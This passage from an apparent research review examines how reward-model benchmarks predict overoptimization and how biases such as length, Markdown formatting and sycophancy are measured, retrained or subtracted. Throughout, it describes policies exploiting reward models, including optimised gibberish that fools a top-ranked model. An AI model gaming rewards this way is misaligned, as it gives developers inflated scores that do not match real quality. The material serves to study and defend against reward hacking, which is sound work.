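Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, compared 16 ways of building a benchmark. They used 14 public reward models and mathematics problems, where the gold reward can simply be whether the answer is right. For each problem, a policy wrote 1,024 responses, and the researchers tracked the proxy and gold scores as best-of-n chose from more and more of them. They summarised the gap between the two fitted curves as

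γ = ∫ |f − g| / ∫ f

where f is the gold curve, g the proxy curve, and both integrals run up to the largest distance from the initial policy. A γ of 0 means that the proxy score rises exactly as the gold score does. Measuring γ took over 500,000 responses per reward model, so a small benchmark that predicted it would save a great deal of computing.

The table gives r², the share of the variation in γ that the benchmark score explains, for seven of the designs and two policies. The first row is the design of RewardBench's mathematics pairs, and the fourth follows RM-Bench.

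| Correct responses | Wrong responses | Scoring | r², MetaMath-Mistral 7B | r², Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human solution | GPT-4 without RLHF | One pair | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Human solution | One of various models | One pair | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Human solution rewritten by GPT-4o | One of various models | One pair | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o in three styles | GPT-4o in three styles | Average of nine pairs | 0.41 | 0.32 |
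| GPT-4o in three styles | Three models | Average of nine pairs | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Three models | Three models | Average of nine pairs | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| Three models | Three models | Every correct response must beat every wrong one | 0.94 | 0.84 |

Kim, Kang and colleagues conclude that a benchmark's correct and wrong responses should differ as little as possible except in correctness. Human solutions averaged 219 tokens and machine-written ones 407, so a reward model could do well or badly on the first two designs because of length alone. They also recommend making several comparisons per problem and using responses from many different models. The RM-Bench design may have done poorly here because restyling one response three times adds little variety.

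RM-Bench can still be a good test of style bias. On mathematics problems, γ depends largely on whether the reward model can recognise a right answer, and solutions from different models test that more thoroughly than one solution written in three styles. For a chat policy that learns to pad its answers, the reward model's ability to resist style may matter more. The researchers also tested code and safety, with nine reward models, but not open-ended chat.

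Designs that tracked γ more closely generally predicted PPO results better too, but only up to a point. One design had an r² of nearly 0.9 for γ but only 0.74 for PPO, while another reached 0.83 for PPO. With only 14 reward models, that difference could easily be chance. Since γ comes from best-of-n, a benchmark tuned to match it may fit that method too closely. Kim, Kang and colleagues therefore recommend using γ to check a benchmark and not as the goal, citing Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

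Another reason not to rely on γ alone is that even best-of-1,024 would almost never return text that the policy writes once in a billion responses. A developer could therefore have a benchmark that predicts γ perfectly and still learn nothing from it about exploits that rare.

### RewardBench 2 and its top-ranked model

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) follows some of these lessons. It has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions from real users, with responses from 20 models. In five of the six domains, the reward model has to score one correct response above three wrong ones, so guessing gives 25%. The sixth has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, and penalises strong preferences among those answers. Leading models scored about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench.

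Across 113 reward models, the average score correlated strongly (0.87) with best-of-16 results on seven other benchmarks. But the two tasks are very similar, because picking the best of 16 ordinary responses is much like picking the best of four.

The benchmark was far less informative for PPO. Malik and colleagues trained policies against 17 reward models. Low-scoring reward models tended to produce worse policies, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good ones, as long as they matched the policy's base model and training prompts. Some of the highest-scoring reward models hardly improved the policy because they were built on a different base model. The researchers conclude that a good score is necessary but not sufficient for successful training.

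They also reported each policy at its best point during training. A careful developer would choose a policy this way, but it leaves out any over-optimisation after that point. Two reward models could therefore look equally good even if the policy trained on one of them would have collapsed a few hundred steps later.

Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B ranked first, with an average of 84.1%, but Zhang and colleagues' optimised gibberish fooled it every time. Adding random gibberish to the benchmark would not have exposed this weakness, because only the patterns the search found scored highly.

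### Changing the wording of benchmark items

Altering a fixed test's items without changing which response is better can make the test more demanding. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) did this to the original RewardBench with 28 transformations of three types.

| Type | Examples |
|---|---|
| Fixed templates | Put ten quotation marks on each side of the text, add spaces around punctuation |
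| Imitations of natural variation | Paraphrase, translate into Spanish and back, add typing errors |
| Changes for one domain | Shorten the variable names in a program, swap the format of two mathematical answers |

All ten leading reward models tested lost accuracy when benchmark inputs were transformed. In RewardBench's mathematics pairs, correct and wrong solutions use different answer formats, and swapping those formats cut accuracy from over 95% to as low as 73%. Some other transformations pushed accuracy below 50%.

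Wu and colleagues trained a reward model themselves in the standard way, and for this model they also report the average over all transformations in each part of the benchmark.

| Part of RewardBench | Original accuracy | After transformation | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 15.3 |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 16.6 |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 9.2 |
| Mathematics and code | 86.6% | 65.9% | 20.7 |

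The drops probably reflect both kinds of error. Every model got worse, so some of the weakness is shared, and the format swap suggests that a common cause is how RewardBench's pairs were built. But the models were not equally vulnerable to each change. Of the seven reward models that output a score directly, the one with the best original accuracy lost first place under 18 of the 28 transformations.

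Wu and colleagues trained a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores. The accuracy it lost on transformed chat examples shrank from 15.3 points to 7.9, and it also became more robust to transformations unlike paraphrasing. The 28 weaknesses therefore seem to come partly from a single general sensitivity to wording. The training also lowered accuracy on the original chat examples by about 3 points.

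These averages still understate what a search could do, because a search would use whichever transformation works best on each item. If each of ten transformations independently reversed the reward model's choice on 15% of pairs, at least one would succeed on about 80% of pairs. Wu and colleagues designed their transformations by hand, without targeting a particular reward model, and they expect learned attacks to do more damage.

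### Testing on what the policy writes

The alternative to a better fixed test is to run the optimisation and examine the result. *CriticHack* (2026) does this for robots. It trains policies against reward models that judge images or video, repeats each training run independently, and checks the policies against outcomes measured in a simulator. These outcomes serve as the gold reward. They don't depend on appearance, so they need not share the reward models' visual biases, but no such simulator exists for open-ended writing.

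Testing on a policy's own outputs can also mislead, as Cieślak and Łubiński (2026) show in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*. Suppose a task has two requirements and a separate model, called a verifier, checks one of them. In their experiment on school mathematics, an answer had to be correct and to have its result in a box, and the verifier checked only the box. The usual measure of such a verifier is the AUC, the probability that it scores a random successful output above a random failed one. Let q be the share of failed outputs that have the box but the wrong answer. Then

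AUC = (1 − q) · A_own + q · A_cross

where A_own is the AUC against failures without a box, which the verifier should catch, and A_cross is the AUC against failures with a box, which are not its job. A_cross is therefore close to 0.5.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs with a box | 42% | 98% |
| Fully successful outputs | 30% | 65% |
| q | 0.16 | 0.96 |
| A_own | 0.997 | 0.995 |
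| Overall AUC | 0.92 | 0.51 |

The policy improved and the verifier remained almost perfect at its own task, but the overall AUC fell nearly to chance. The policy had stopped leaving out the box, so its outputs contained hardly any of the failures the verifier could catch. A developer who saw only the last row might replace a good verifier. In another experiment, on electrocardiogram data, Cieślak and Łubiński found that retraining the verifier in response to such a drop made it worse on outputs from other sources. Keeping examples of the missing failures in the data prevented this.

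If a policy has stopped flattering users because of some other penalty, a developer can't tell from its new outputs whether the reward model still overrates flattery. Developers should therefore keep matched pairs containing a known exploit in the test set after the policy stops using it.

### What high and low scores are evidence for

If reward models with different base models and training data get hard scores well below 50% on RM-Bench, that is good evidence of a systematic style bias. A policy is likely to exploit such a bias because it can do so with small changes to ordinary text.

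A high benchmark score is evidence that a reward model lacks the biases the benchmark tests, at about the strength those biases have in the test pairs. It is almost no evidence that the model lacks adversarial exploits, because a model with a rare, severe error will pass a test of 1,000 ordinary pairs nearly as often as a model without one. Consistent with this, when Bukharin and colleagues trained a reward model against adversarial exploits, its RewardBench score stayed nearly the same.

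A search that finds no exploit is better evidence, but only about the region it covered. Zhang and colleagues' attack succeeded on about 1% of outputs before training and on all of them by the end, so someone who tested only the untrained attack would have judged the reward model fairly robust. A report of a search that found no exploit therefore needs to include how many responses the search scored, how far the policy moved from its starting point and whether a KL penalty limited that movement.

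## What retraining and correction reveal about the cause

An error specific to one network should disappear when a developer trains a new network on the same comparisons, because the new network will make different errors. A bias that comes from the comparisons should reappear in each new network until the developer changes the comparisons.

Most researchers who have retrained or corrected reward models wanted to repair them, so their results are only indirect evidence about causes. A repair can work without addressing the original cause. Suppose a reward model favors long answers because of its base model's pretraining. Training it on enough comparisons in which the short answer wins will remove that bias, even though comparison data didn't cause it. A successful repair is therefore weaker evidence about the cause than a control run on unchanged data.

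### The same data with new seeds

Wang, Donoway and Murfet come closest to a direct test. Before changing anything, they trained Gemma 2 9B on the Skywork comparisons with five random seeds. Accuracy on RM-Bench's hard comparisons averaged 42.4%, with a standard deviation of only 1.2 points between seeds, and accuracy on the hard chat comparisons averaged 29.9%, with a standard deviation of 1.7. A quirk of one training run would not recur in the same direction five times, so the style bias must come from something the runs shared, such as the comparisons, the base model or the training method.

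The researchers chose the weights for the reweighting described earlier by estimating how each comparison affected the losses on RM-Bench's easy and hard pairs, and gave more weight to comparisons that worked against the style bias. They calculated the weights on the 9B model only and reused them for three other base models.

| Base model | Hard accuracy, original data | Hard accuracy, reweighted data |
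|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 41.5% | 57.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 42.4% | 56.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 44.3% | 57.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.6% | 49.4% |

By the rough calculation used earlier for RM-Bench, the 9B model's style shift fell from 0.67 to 0.23, while its content signal fell only from 0.48 to 0.40.

On the original data, all four base models scored below 50%, which suggests that the bias comes largely from the comparisons. But reweighting hardly helped Llama, which gained 2.8 points with a standard error of 1.6. If the same comparisons made every model favor long, formatted answers, reweighting should have helped Llama about as much as Gemma. The base model therefore seems to partly determine which comparisons cause the bias.

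The reweighting also removed a push towards style and added a push against it, because the researchers swapped the winner and the loser in the roughly 5% of comparisons that received negative weights. This would have reduced a bias from pretraining too. The experiment with lists by Zhang, Xiong and colleagues separates the effect of the data from that of pretraining more clearly. Their reward model was almost neutral after they had removed every list from the data, so pretraining had not given it much bias towards lists.

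### Retraining on the exploits

Bukharin and colleagues retrained reward models on the exploits found by their search for disagreement. They paired each exploit with an ordinary response that the target scored above average, and labelled the ordinary response as the winner without asking a rater. They added about 1,000 such pairs to the original data, trained a new reward model from scratch and searched it for exploits again. After two rounds, the search no longer succeeded.

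Policies trained against the new reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as policies trained against an ordinary one. The reward model's RewardBench score rose only from 83.3 to 84.0. The researchers had used RewardBench to choose which version of each reward model to keep, so that selection may partly explain why the scores are so close.

The original exploits might well have disappeared without the added pairs. In the controlled trial, a second model trained on the same comparisons in a different order gave those exploits low scores. The need for a second round is more informative. The search could still find errors in the first retrained model, so training a new network was not enough by itself. The search failed only after the data included examples of both sets of errors.

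Some other attacks would probably still succeed, because this search cannot find errors that both of its reward models share. A good second test would be a search that uses only the target's score, like the search for gibberish by Zhang, Huo and colleagues.

Ordinary reinforcement learning also searches differently from the original attack, so the longer period of improvement suggests that the protection extends beyond that attack. However, adding many more than 1,000 adversarial pairs made the trained policies worse. The researchers suspect that the reward model overfits to the pairs because they are too similar. A rival method that uses random responses to other prompts as bad examples also did quite well, though training was less stable. Part of the protection may therefore come from training on any clearly bad text rather than from correcting particular errors.

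### Retraining against a named feature

Bharadwaj and colleagues targeted their retraining at the five features they had tested on people. They took Skywork comparisons in which neither response had a given feature and used GPT-4o to add it to the losing response. The original winner remained the preferred response, while the losing one was now also, for example, full of jargon. They then fine-tuned existing reward models on these pairs and some ordinary comparisons from Chatbot Arena.

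On average, the reward models' disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5% of pairs, and the gap between the models' skew and the human skew fell from 20.5 points to 10.0. RewardBench scores hardly changed. The results differed greatly between features, though.

| Feature | Change in disagreement with people |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 points |
| Jargon | −17.1 points |
| Length | −3.4 points |
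| Sycophancy | +3.8 points |
| Structure | +4.7 points |

The two increases are overcorrections. Before retraining, the reward models rewarded structure about as much as people preferred it, and sycophancy slightly less. The new pairs always penalize the feature, so training on them pushed the models' preference for it below the human level. Length may have improved so little partly because the human votes on it were close to random.

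The large improvements for vagueness and jargon show that new data can change these preferences. They are consistent with the bias coming from an imbalance in the original labels, but also with it coming from pretraining. The researchers fine-tuned existing networks, so they did not test whether a new network trained on the original data would develop the same bias. A stronger test would remove the imbalance without penalizing the feature, then train several networks from scratch.

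This kind of retraining also requires someone to name the feature first. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to propose features that might explain why a reward model scored one response above another. They checked each proposal by adding the feature to the lower-scoring response and removing it from the higher-scoring one. Even with the best version, only 48% of proposals passed both checks. They then wrote the suspicious features into losing responses and fine-tuned the reward model, much as Bharadwaj and colleagues had done.

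### Subtracting a bias from a trained model

A developer can also correct a reward model without retraining it. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) measured biases in five reward models. Four were recent and strong, three from the Skywork series and one from the Allen Institute for AI. The fifth was an older model built on DeBERTa.

Their correction works on the network's internal state h just before it calculates the score. They average h over responses with a feature and over otherwise similar responses without it, take the difference, and scale it to length 1 to get a direction p. The corrected state is

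h′ = h − (p · h) p

so the score can no longer depend on how far h extends along p. The method removes a bias cleanly only if the network represents the feature along roughly one direction and that direction carries little else of value.

| Bias | What the researchers found | Effect of the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Length | The older model favoured wordy solutions to mathematics problems, and several newer ones penalised them | Much smaller |
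| Uncertainty | Accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer began with a hedge | Smaller in all five models |
| Position | Preference for an option changed with its place in a list | Smaller in three models |
| Sycophancy | Models often preferred a wrong answer that the user had suggested | No reduction without other losses |
| Model style | Scores rose or fell with a text's resemblance to particular language models' writing | Too entangled with content for a simple correction |

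Fein and colleagues call the first three biases low-complexity and the last two high-complexity. Removing the first three together lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%.

The reversal of the length bias is the best clue to a cause. Developers of the newer models had curated the training data to remove a preference for wordiness, and these models sometimes scored a concise wrong solution above a wordy correct one. This suggests that the data can set the direction of the bias as well as its size, although the older and newer models also differ in other ways. The direction also depends on the text. The Skywork model built on Llama penalised wordy mathematics solutions here but still slightly favoured long, formatted answers on RM-Bench.

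The sycophancy test used only questions that a reward model could answer correctly without the user's suggestion. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models preferred it 24% to 63% of the time. Among models built on Llama 3.1 8B, Skywork's did so 31% of the time and the Allen Institute's 58%. Skywork's model built on Qwen3 8B, trained with the same pipeline as its Llama model, did so 24% of the time. Training therefore seems to have mattered more than the base model, but there was only one network of each kind, so variation between training runs could explain some of the difference.

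The correction could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or doing other damage. This could be because the raters' labels rewarded agreement whether the user was right or wrong, or because sycophancy is too complicated for a method that removes one direction. The complexity of a bias describes how one network stores it, and the researchers calculated p separately for each reward model. An error found in only one network could also lie along a single direction, so low complexity is no evidence that a bias is shared.

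### Suppressing one model's features in another

In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) carried a correction from one network to others. They used sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite a model's internal state as a combination of a few features from a very large set. The autoencoders came from the base model Llama 3.1 8B and had 131,072 features at each layer.

GPT-4.1 mini wrote 500 pairs of responses with the same wording, one in Markdown and one in plain text. Sun and colleagues ran them through a Skywork reward model and looked for features that were consistently more active on the Markdown version. Most were in the first few layers, and some responded to specific marks, such as the double asterisks for bold type. The researchers then set the top ten features to zero in five other reward models. The last two columns apply the earlier rough calculation to their RM-Bench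 results.

| Reward model | Easy accuracy | Hard accuracy | Style shift | Content signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| URM | 83.9% → 72.7% | 53.7% → 67.9% | 0.45 → 0.07 | 0.54 → 0.53 |
| QRM | 87.8% → 75.9% | 47.5% → 56.1% | 0.61 → 0.27 | 0.55 → 0.43 |
| Allen Institute, base Llama | 85.5% → 72.4% | 51.0% → 52.3% | 0.52 → 0.27 | 0.54 → 0.33 |
| Allen Institute, instruction-tuned Llama | 90.7% → 75.9% | 43.8% → 52.0% | 0.74 → 0.33 | 0.58 → 0.38 |
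| Tulu 3 | 91.9% → 54.2% | 33.9% → 62.3% | 0.91 → −0.10 | 0.49 → 0.21 |

Hard accuracy rose by 14.2 points for URM and 28.4 for Tulu 3, and easy accuracy fell for every model. Some loss on easy pairs is expected when a style bias is removed, since style favours the correct answer there. But Tulu 3 also lost 10 points on the normal pairs, where style is equal, so the change damaged its judgement of content. Damage alone pulls accuracy towards 50%, so it could explain up to 16 of the 28.4 points, but not the rest of the rise to 62.3%.

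Switching off features chosen in the Skywork model reduced the style shift in all five models. It would have had no consistent effect on the others if each reward model had developed its own way of recognising and rewarding Markdown. The scoring tests described earlier can show that several models make the same error, and this experiment suggests that they make it through some of the same internal features.

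The evidence is narrower than it would be from five unrelated models. URM is a fine-tuned version of the Skywork model where the researchers found the features, and QRM started from a later version of that Skywork model. The other three all come from the Allen Institute. The content signal fell by a third or more in the Allen Institute models but hardly changed in URM.

All six models also descend from Llama 3.1 8B, as do the autoencoders. Features that detect asterisks in the first layers are probably inherited from the base model, and a reward model that penalised Markdown would need to detect it too. The experiment therefore shows that reward models from one family share a way of recognising Markdown, but it is weaker evidence about why they came to reward it. Sun and colleagues also tested a reward model built on Gemma, using features identified in that model with Gemma's own autoencoders,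 and hard accuracy rose from 39.1% to 44.8%. This shows that the method works on another family, but it doesn't test whether the two families share features.

### When correcting one bias strengthens another

All these corrections, apart from the adversarial retraining, target biases chosen in advance. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) show in *Reward Bias Substitution* what can happen to other biases. They trained the small model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against a strong Skywork reward model, subtracting a penalty for each token, and ran four seeds at each of three penalty strengths.

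| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change. Without the penalty, confidence and trivia accuracy stayed where they had been before training, so the penalty caused them to change. The proposed explanation is that a policy penalized for length drops hedges because they use up tokens and reward models already score hedging lower. Very short answers might also be less accurate because they leave less room for reasoning, and this experiment cannot fully separate the two effects.

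Correcting one bias can strengthen another, as a small calculation shows. Suppose the reward model gives one point for each standard deviation of extra length or confidence, and the two features are normally distributed under the reference policy. With λ = 1, the ideal policy raises each feature by its own reward plus ρ times the other feature's reward, where ρ is the correlation between the two features. A correction then removes the reward for length.

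| Correlation ρ | Rise in length, before → after | Rise in confidence, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.5 → −0.5 | 0.5 → 1.0 |
| 0 | 1.0 → 0 | 1.0 → 1.0 |
| +0.5 | 1.5 → 0.5 | 1.5 → 1.0 |

In the first row, the policy's overconfidence doubles although the reward for confidence hasn't changed. A developer who looked only at the outputs would see one exploit vanish after the correction and another grow. Adversarial exploits show the same pattern under new seeds, so the developer might conclude that the reward model has random quirks when it has two stable biases. In the last row, the policy still writes longer answers after the reward for length is gone. The developer might decide that the length bias survived the correction, when the remaining length is a by-product of confidence.

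Testing the reward model on matched pairs for both features, before and after the correction, would prevent either mistake because it measures the rewards directly. It would not show what a policy will do, which also depends on the correlation in the policy's own responses. Lamparth and colleagues prove this more generally. They keep the reward model, the correction and the test data fixed and vary only the reference policy. Depending on that policy, the same correction can succeed, succeed while strengthening another bias, replace one bias with another, or overshoot and lower true quality. Every score calculated on the fixed test data is identical in all four cases, even if the tester knows the true quality of each response.

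They also retested a published length correction that adjusts scores after the reward model has produced them. Across all responses to one set of prompts, it cut the average correlation between length and reward from 0.32 to 0.04. But a policy gains from differences between responses to the same prompt, and within prompts, all four recent reward models gave shorter responses higher scores after the correction. In three of them, this correlation was stronger than the original one. The method of Fein and colleagues did better in the same retest, improving results for four of the five reward models.

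To tell these outcomes apart, a developer has to train or select one policy with the original reward and another with the corrected reward, then compare their true quality and several other features. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, with two or more reference policies. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed had enough reported results to show that it had removed one bias without strengthening another, and even a full set of measurements would cover only the features the developer chose to track.
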